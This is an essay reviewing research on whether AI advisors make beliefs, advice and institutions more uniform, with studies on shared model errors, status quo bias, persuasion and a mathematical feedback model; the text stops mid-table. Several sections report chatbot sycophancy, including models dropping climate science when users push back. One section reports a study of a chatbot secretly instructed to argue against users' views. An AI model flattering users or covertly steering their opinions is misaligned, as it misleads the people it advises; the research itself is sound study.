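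The gains from retrieval were greater for topics tied to the United States than for those tied to many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. Wright and colleagues could compare the English and local Wikipedia editions for eight countries. For five of them, the models' claims matched the English edition significantly better than the local one, and for the other three the difference was not significant. An English speaker who asks about tenancy customs in Japan may therefore get the account that English speakers usually give.

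The comparison with search is about what a whole population could come across. Few people read 40 web pages before deciding what they think about nuclear weapons, and everyone who clicks only the top link gets the same page. The score measures variety, not accuracy, so a false claim on a web page raises it as much as a true one. Each score also describes a single system, so two systems with equal scores might make the same claims or entirely different ones.

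### Resemblance between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, directly compared more than 70 models. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how closely the lists matched. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

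When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. National origin made little difference. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model from Alibaba, which is also Chinese. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most answers called time a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

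In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to the comparison with unrelated requests, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a format. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Jiang and colleagues now describe their unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

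Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the idea in each metaphor, which avoids the similarity scores. Of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river, versus 90.2% in the original team's data. Weaver metaphors were much less common, and the other answers were scattered across many rare ones. So the models share a strong favorite, but people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Only human answers to the same request could show whether the models' answers vary less than people's. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

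Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on other creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Together with the remaining similarity that the critics could not explain, this makes some resemblance between models fairly likely, at least for creative work. The evidence is weaker for advice, because well over half of the requests that Jiang and colleagues gathered asked for creative content. A lack of variety in creative content, such as metaphors for time, does not harm institutions like tenancy law.

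### The same mistakes

Accurate models will often agree because they are often right, and that kind of agreement is not a concern. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. In a second test, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar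 mistakes.

Here too, models could easily agree more often than chance would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Students sitting the same exam also fall for the same ones. Some of the best models' remaining errors may also be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong, which would give the models good reason to agree. These figures therefore can't show that models share more mistakes than people do, but they do show that a second model is a poor check on the first.

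How useful a second chatbot's opinion is depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of legal questions wrong, and each question has three equally tempting wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. When the chatbots agreed, a tenant relying on them would be misled about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 6% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The tenant would then be misled about 4% of the time when the chatbots agreed. A second opinion would still help, since one chatbot alone would mislead the tenant 10% of the time, but it would help much less than it seems to.

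The same team simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. Many of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared error may account for only part of the difference.

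### A shared lean toward existing policy

Models can also lean the same way on questions with no established right answer. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo found such a lean in advice on climate policy. The researchers wrote 24 dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off in each dilemma at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. Six chatbots answered the resulting 4,800 prompts, giving 28,800 answers in total.

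In one pair of scenarios, a political staffer asked a chatbot about a proposed rule to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the rule. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

On average, the chatbots advised going ahead with a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, so the tendency to favor existing policies doesn't seem to be specific to one company. The six chatbots may still have disagreed on some dilemmas, because the rest of the variation includes chance as well as the framing and the size of the trade-off.

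The study also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The two averages give a smaller odds ratio, (0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.34 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 4.5. The most likely explanation is that the researchers held the dilemma constant when they estimated the ratio, whereas 4.5 comes from pooling dilemmas of very different difficulty. This kind of pooling moves an odds ratio toward 1, as these invented figures show.

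| Dilemmas | Go ahead, existing policy | Go ahead, new policy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to accept | 91% | 57% | 7.6 |
| Hard to accept | 48% | 11% | 7.5 |
| Both pooled | 69.5% | 34% | 4.4 |

The handling of answers that were not a clear yes or no could also explain part of the gap. Either way, the plain shares are easier to interpret. DeWeerdt (2026) wrote in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course, when the share of such advice had only doubled.

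A tendency to answer "no" might also produce some of this pattern. In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect answered "no" both times, first to the pause and then to its repeal. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models leaned toward "no" so strongly that rewording a question could reverse the advice. The models also favored inaction more than people did.

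An older experiment avoids that problem because it didn't ask yes-or-no questions. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), 24 simulated people chose among four ways to divide a budget between highways and car safety. The experiment varied which division was labeled as the current one. Every model tested showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less. A preference for "no" can't explain that result, so at least part of the lean toward the status quo is probably a real preference for whatever is in place.

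Models from different makers may have picked up the same bias from the same human writing. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested a related bias, loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without a research paper to rely on, ChatGPT weighted losses only about 10% more heavily than gains. When the researchers showed models a report of how people had behaved in an experiment, the models' choices shifted toward that behavior, and a report on fewer than 50 people moved them about as much as one on more than 10,000. Because the researchers supplied those reports in the prompt, the experiment shows how readily models copy people, but not what they absorbed in training.

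#### Cars, recipes and heating

The Waterloo team also asked everyday questions, bringing the total to almost 55,000 prompts across 11 models. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people were already buying them.

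Recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the lean. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating advice favored heat pumps. The lean may be missing from recipes because someone who asks for one wants something to cook and has no existing arrangement to defend. The test was also weaker than the one with policy dilemmas, where the researchers changed only whether the policy already existed, so even a modest lean was easy to detect. A lean in heating advice might be harder to separate from ordinary considerations such as price and climate.

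#### What the lean would do to rules

Douglass North thought that societies correct bad rules by trying alternatives. If officials followed advice like this, they would adopt fewer new rules and repeal fewer existing ones, much as if every change needed a supermajority. Countries wouldn't necessarily become more alike. If one country makes landlords pay for repainting and its neighbor doesn't, the same chatbot might defend each country's existing rule to its own officials.

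That caution could be useful, because existing rules sometimes reflect experience that a newcomer can't see. Wynes suggested that favoring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice. A reformer can also get around this preference by asking how to draft a new deposit law instead of whether to have one. Another way, which Wynes recommends, is to ask the chatbot to make the case for something new. The experiment measured only what chatbots advised, not how the advice affected real decisions, which would depend on who asks and how much they defer to it.

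### Where models part ways

A long-running survey of leading academic economists on policy questions provides a useful test. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 propositions from the survey, had them choose one of five responses to each, and compared the results with 45,983 answers from 179 economists. The table shows the results for one recent model from each company and excludes economists who gave no opinion.

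| Response | Economists | Claude | OpenAI | Gemini | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 49.5% | 64.2% | 59.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 32.9% | 19.9% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 20.3% | 43.7% | 34.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 4.1% |

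All five models almost never strongly agreed with the propositions, but they differed widely in how often they disagreed or were unsure. Claude was unsure a third of the time, while xAI's Grok almost never was. The American Grok also disagreed more often than the Chinese DeepSeek, so the maker's country doesn't explain the pattern.

Depending on the model, 45% to 65% of answers exactly matched the economists' most common response. Matches were rarer where the economists were divided, which Gürdal and Torul attribute to the lack of a single clear signal in the training text. Although the models' answers differed, 13 of the 15 sided more readily with market-oriented economists than with those who favor intervention. Each model answered every proposition once, with the same wording and random variation turned off, so the results may exaggerate how fixed its positions are.

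AI advisors also differ in how strongly they push their own views on public policy. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. It first made each model choose a side, then asked for advice as a user who already leaned one way. All six slanted their advice toward their own side, but by very different amounts. On public policy, the models ranged from going along with the user almost completely to pressing their own position, and some declined to take a side. Two chatbots that privately favor the same side could therefore give the same user different advice.

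The advice a chatbot gives can depend more on the user than on the choice of chatbot. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, models asked for advice were 49% more likely than people to affirm the asker's existing view. This can also happen with factual questions. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back. Every chatbot on the market may tend to agree with its users, but this makes their advice less uniform, because users start with different opinions.

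The wording of a request also affects a model's answers when the user has no opinion to flatter. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five new ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The rewording spread the answers more evenly across ideas but didn't reliably increase the number of distinct ideas.

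### Which questions get the same answer

AI advisors are most likely to agree on questions that many people have already answered in writing, in much the same way. For example, most chatbots will correctly state what a national deposit law says, and when one gets it wrong, there is a fair chance that another will make the same mistake. Advisors also tend to favor the same answers to open-ended requests, and when asked whether to change a policy, they tend to be reluctant to recommend it.

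AI advisors agree least on questions that divide experts, as many questions of economic policy do, and on personal disputes, where the answer depends on who is asking. A landlord and a tenant who consult different chatbots may well get the same account of the law, but each may also be told that they are the one being reasonable. If so, AI advice will be most uniform about what the law says and what people normally do. People seldom argue about these beliefs, which Greif and Mokyr called cognitive rules.

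## Whether similar advice makes people's beliefs more alike

Chatbots that all gave the same account of deposit law would make tenants' beliefs more alike only if the tenants accepted and remembered it. Research on whether AI makes people more alike often measures something other than beliefs, such as how people write.

Suppose two tenants each use a chatbot to write to their landlords. Both letters may use the same polite phrases, which is convergence in wording. Both may propose splitting the cost of the paint, which is convergence in ideas. If both tenants now tell a pollster that the deposit rules are fair, their stated opinions have converged. If both now expect a court to take their side, and refuse to pay for that reason, their mental models have converged.

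Institutions depend most on mental models, because people decide whether to pay, sue or give in based on what they expect from a court or a neighbor. Elections and public consultations also depend on stated opinions, whatever people privately expect. A variety of ideas matters when a rule fails and people need to think of a replacement. Wording matters least, except where an official has only a text to judge.

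### Writing that sounds the same

The largest body of evidence is about wording. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 880,000 texts in three studies for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The first study tracked, month by month, how much writing complexity varied among Reddit stories, among local news articles and among computer science abstracts. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been declining among the abstracts. The amount of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

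The researchers then took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT and had three models polish them. They report that variance fell significantly, by 21% to 50%, but rose in one of the twelve main comparisons, where Meta's Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

This is weak evidence about beliefs, because the polished texts mostly kept their meaning. 87% of them scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Someone who has a chatbot tidy an essay against rent control still opposes rent control. In the second study, software that guessed authors' politics from their prose misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often after the rewriting, even though no author had changed party.

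Claims about AI and culture sometimes overlook this gap. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* suggests that AI may be shaping readers' worldviews. The article describes an opinion piece that reviewed other people's studies and did not track anyone's beliefs.

AI help can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people without a firm view may simply have relied on it more.

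A second test avoids that problem. The team gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a common direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for such cars. A Claude model, asked only to fix the grammar, added that this was true until the country could introduce them efficiently. A similarity score can stay high after an edit like that, which may be why Sourati and colleagues found so little change in content.

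Even then, the student's belief may be the same as before. But some institutions make decisions based on what people write. Abdulhai and colleagues studied a leading machine-learning conference where AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews. Those reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. AI could therefore change which research gets accepted even if no reviewer's beliefs change.

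### What persuasion experiments say about ordinary advice

Persuasion experiments measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, randomly chosen members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved theirs by 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional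 fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

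These numbers measure how much AI can change people's beliefs when someone instructs it to persuade them and pays them to listen. Ordinary advice is also long and full of claims, so it might change beliefs without anyone intending it to. But a persuader chooses claims that all support one side, while an ordinary answer may include claims on each side whose effects partly cancel out.

An advisor that argued for the same position with everybody would probably narrow disagreement, because it would persuade opponents. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans. But rival campaigns could equally use AI to push their audiences' beliefs further apart.

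AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change a shared belief for long, unless people keep asking or act on what they learned. For example, a tenant who wins back a deposit has better reason to remember the rule than one who only read about it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each voter's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified version,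 and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers recoded the answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of about 21.

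The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. The opinions of those who did see it mentioned shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after the open conversation. Passing remarks, which typically totaled about 54 words over a whole conversation, may just be a weak form of argument. The chatbot was also pushing supporters and opponents toward each other, so a larger effect would probably have made their opinions more alike.

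A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer than either main result to the case of the tenant, who raises the subject and wants an answer. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favorable account and others a balanced one. The favorable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slant that many chatbots share could therefore have a modest effect on opinion about the subjects people ask about and very little effect on other opinions.

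People seldom ask AI advisors about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude chatbot concerned elections or voting during one week in September 2026. If similar advice makes beliefs more alike, the effect should appear sooner in beliefs about medicine, money or renting than in beliefs about party politics.

### Correcting financial mistakes

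Beliefs about money are a useful test because some popular ones are wrong. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026), three researchers at MIT, asked people to rate ten statements from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 without telling them that all ten were misconceptions. Each person then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four activities.

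| Activity | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief grew stronger by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to correct the misconception | 49 points lower | About 8% |
| Chatbot told only to discuss it | No detectable change | 27.6% |
| Writing out one's own reasons | No detectable change | About 20% |
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |

The corrective chatbot had help from its instructions, which included finance professors' explanations of why the belief was wrong. In an earlier experiment with a similar chatbot, the correction was still measurable ten days later. Participants' beliefs in that experiment moved toward zero, meaning they became unsure of the mistaken belief without adopting the opposite view.

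The chatbot that only discussed the misconception ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the ten statements, it sometimes agreed with a misconception and sometimes rejected it. Some participants may therefore have heard that their mistake was reasonable. The comparison also somewhat favors the corrective chatbot. The researchers dropped 24% of its users from the analysis, partly for straying off topic, but only 1% of the discussion group, who didn't have long conversations.

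Newer chatbots may correct more without special instructions. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation in which virtual people followed the advice that ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave to questions from real people. Over a lifetime, the virtual people spent less while working and built up emergency savings, as economists recommend. The simulation suggests that the advice points people toward common habits, but real people may not follow it, and they may leave things out when they ask. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports on separate work by So and two University of Chicago researchers, who found that people rated human advisors as more competent but could be too embarrassed to tell them about frivolous spending. If people are more open with AI, it may reach mistaken beliefs that human advisors never hear about.

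### Advisors that agree with their users

The strongest reason to doubt that AI makes beliefs converge is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and endorse what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of one user asking whether movies are getting longer and another asking whether they are getting shorter. Both are likely to be told yes, so two people with opposite hunches could consult the same chatbot and both become more certain.

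Experiments have produced this effect. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a study of 3,285 people and four political topics, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought they were unbiased. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. If the landlord and the tenant both had such a conversation, they would be harder to reconcile.

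Those experiments mostly show what an especially agreeable chatbot does. The most direct test of an ordinary one is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products, or talked with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

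The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Counting marginally significant effects, choices converged in 10 of the 30 tasks and diverged in one. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

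A narrower gap between two groups doesn't guarantee a smaller spread overall, because people within each group may also differ more or less than before. For two groups of equal size,

total variance = average variance within the groups + (gap ÷ 2)².

Suppose the gap starts at 1 standard deviation and the variance within each group is 0.75, so that the total variance is 1. If an effect of the size Conlon and Schwardmann found shrinks the gap to 0.78 and nothing else changes, the total variance falls by about a tenth, to 0.90. If advice also made people within each group differ more, that would offset some or all of the reduction.

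Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot made people's choices more alike because it gave them new information. Accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer, and choices converged more when the chatbot's replies contained more facts or objections. Users may also discount flattery they have come to expect. Consistent with that, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

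This result seems to conflict with the financial experiment, in which an ordinary discussion strengthened some people's mistakes. The model's age can't fully explain the difference, because half of Conlon and Schwardmann's chats also ran on GPT-4o. A likelier reason is that Ross and colleagues chose the misconception each person believed most and had them defend it first, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants only leaned toward an answer to a problem they had just read. Those participants also had back-and-forth conversations, which gave the chatbot more chances to object.

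Agreement with the user therefore seems most likely to have the stronger effect when people arrive with a firm belief, or when the chatbot hears only one side of a quarrel. A common answer is more likely to have the stronger effect when people face an unfamiliar decision and the chatbot tells them something new. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, so the subject alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger. A tenant who has never thought about faded paint will probably adopt the chatbot's account of the rule, while one who is already furious with the landlord may only hear that the anger is justified.

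#### Advice that adapts to the person

Personalization could make chatbots agree with users more, because a chatbot that remembers its users has information about what they would like to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed more with users when given a stored profile of them, although GPT 5.1 did not. The evidence on personal advice is more mixed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared nine models' answers to open-ended personal questions. Personalized answers were warmer, but in eight of the nine models they were also less likely to accept the user's description of the problem.

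Personalization may also make advice more persuasive. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either read a statement on a controversial topic or debate the topic with a chatbot that started with its own position. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position shifted much more, toward that of the person it was talking to. Personalization increased both shifts. When the gap between a person and the chatbot closes because the chatbot's position changes, people's opinions stay as far apart from each other as they were.

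Chatbots may also reduce political divisions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that defied their expectations of a party's supporters, for example by playing a supporter of the other party who agreed with them. The researchers measured hostility between the parties' supporters, how far apart people thought the parties were, and how far apart their own positions were. They report that polarization fell, but only a fall in the last measure would mean that opinions grew more alike.

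Whether similar advice makes people's beliefs more alike may depend largely on whom they talk to afterward. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions in which a neutral chatbot pulled like-minded members away from extreme views but made little difference in mixed groups. A personalized chatbot had the largest effect. No people took part, so these results are a hypothesis about real groups.

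### Whether AI can widen the range of ideas

AI advice could make beliefs within each field more alike while widening the range of ideas across fields. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* that AI turns specialized knowledge into standard pieces, which outsiders can understand and combine with pieces from other fields. A housing official who knows nothing about shipping or construction could ask an AI how those industries handle disputed payments, learn that a neutral third party often holds the money, and propose the same for deposits. The official would learn only the textbook account of shipping, but housing policy would gain an option.

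Ghafouri thinks this happens only if people question and rework what AI tells them. The paper's model of why they often don't compares the value of a good result, *B*, with the effort of getting it. Writing *p* for the chance of success as the person sees it and *c* for the effort, a person relies on AI when

(*p*(AI) − *p*(own)) × *B* > *c*(AI) − *c*(own).

Suppose a good answer is worth 10, finding it alone takes effort worth 4, and asking a chatbot takes effort worth 0.5. Asking the chatbot saves effort worth 3.5, so the person will rely on it even if they think its chance of being right is up to 35 percentage points lower than their own. People who save effort in this way have little reason to look in distant fields.

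Recombination also needs unusual material. Ghafouri cites research in which the most influential work combined mostly conventional ideas with a few unusual ones, and the unusual ones may be the first to disappear when AI summarizes a field. The theory is untested, and the closest evidence so far doesn't favor it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while science as a whole covered a narrower set of topics. But scientists could still have combined ideas in new ways within those topics.

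### What a test of belief convergence would need

A direct test would follow a whole population, such as the residents of several towns, including people who never use AI but may hear its advice from friends. It would record their beliefs before an AI advisor became available and again over the following months or years. Some towns would also need to get access earlier than others, preferably in random order, so that researchers could separate the advisor's effect from that of a news story or a new law.

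Researchers would measure the spread of beliefs, which can shrink even when the average doesn't change. Suppose they ask tenants how many weeks a deposit claim takes. If the variance of the answers falls from 16 to 9 in towns with early access to the advisor and from 16 to 14 elsewhere, the advisor accounts for a fall of about 5. Researchers could also compare the answers with court records to see whether people were converging on the truth, and track how many tenants file claims to see whether they act on what they say.

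No published study appears to combine these features. The nearest experiments each have some of them.

| Experiment | Longest follow-up | What differed between groups | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Minutes | Ordinary chatbot, more sycophantic chatbot or none | Gap between people leaning opposite ways |
| Ross and colleagues | 10 days | Type of chatbot, or none | Average belief in a misconception |
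| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | The chatbot's instructions | Average opinion on one policy |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 10 months | AI, human persuader or neutral chat | Average opinion on ten policies |

Longer studies of ordinary advice have mostly examined other questions. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a model every day for five days, but it compared personalized with non-personalized models and looked mainly at how people felt and behaved toward AI. Velez and colleagues surveyed the same voters week after week, which is close to what a test would require, but every participant had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Such a group is getting harder to assemble as more people use chatbots. The remaining non-users also tend to be older, so their beliefs would probably differ from users' anyway.

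## What happens when an advisor learns from the people it advises

A tenant may read in a chatbot's answer that landlords must pay for repainting, then repeat the claim on a forum. A developer may later train a new model on the forum's posts. The new model then learns the claim as though the tenant had discovered it independently, and repeats it in answers to other tenants.

Some kinds of learning don't close this loop. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes adapting within a conversation and retrieving stored information about a user from changing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Only a change in parameters affects what the model tells other users. Forum posts can lead to such a change. So can users' ratings of answers, which can shape a model's behavior, according to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*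 (2026).

### A model of the loop

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences in a mathematical model. In the model, *n* people want to know an unknown quantity θ. Each starts with one private signal, *s*ᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent and average zero. The signals are equally informative, so the best available estimate is their simple average, θ̂.

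People then talk to one another. Under the DeGroot rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person's next belief is a weighted average of the current beliefs of everyone they listen to, including themselves:

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*)

*T*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly, then under mild conditions all beliefs settle on one value, the consensus. This consensus can differ from θ̂ because people give more weight to some people's beliefs than to others'.

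Two equations bring in the AI advisor:

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ*a*(*t*)

The advisor's output is *a*(*t*). The training weight αᵢ is how much person *i*'s beliefs influence that output. People have larger training weights if they write more, are easier to find online or attract more engagement, or if a company decides to count them more heavily. Persistence, ρ, is the share of its previous output that the advisor keeps each round, so a low ρ means fast updating. Reliance, βᵢ, is the weight that person *i* gives to the advisor. The advisor's first output is a weighted average of the original signals, and people start hearing from the advisor after one round of talking among themselves.

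The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and θ̂. An advisor improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

### Two neighbors and a paint bill

Suppose Ann and Ben want to know what share of a repainting bill a court would usually make the tenant pay. Ann knows of a case in which the tenant paid nothing, so her signal is 0. Ben knows of one in which the tenant paid everything, so his is 1. The ideal belief is 0.5. Ann gives her own belief a weight of 0.8 and Ben's a weight of 0.2. Ben gives his own belief a weight of 0.6 and Ann's a weight of 0.4.

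Without an advisor, Ann's long-run influence *x* must satisfy *x* = 0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), so *x* = 2/3. Ben's influence is the remaining 1/3. They agree on 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.333, and the learning gap is 0.167.

Ann and Ben now have an advisor with equal training weights, a reliance of 0.3 and a persistence of 0.9. After one conversation Ann believes 0.2 and Ben 0.6, and the advisor's first output is 0.5. Ann's next belief is 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.346.

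| Round | Ann | Ben | Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.458 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.481 |
| In the long run | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.465 |

The gap falls to 0.035. To see why, it helps to rearrange the general solution that Acemoglu and colleagues derived. When everyone relies on the advisor equally,

consensus = *w* × (advisor's first output) + (1 − *w*) × *c*, with *w* = β ÷ (β + 1 − ρ).

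Here *c* is an average of Ann's and Ben's beliefs after their first conversation. Those beliefs already lean toward Ann's original view because Ben listens to her more than she listens to him. The value of *c* depends on the training weights but not on the speed of updating.

| Training weights (Ann, Ben) | ρ | First output | *w* | *c* | Consensus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
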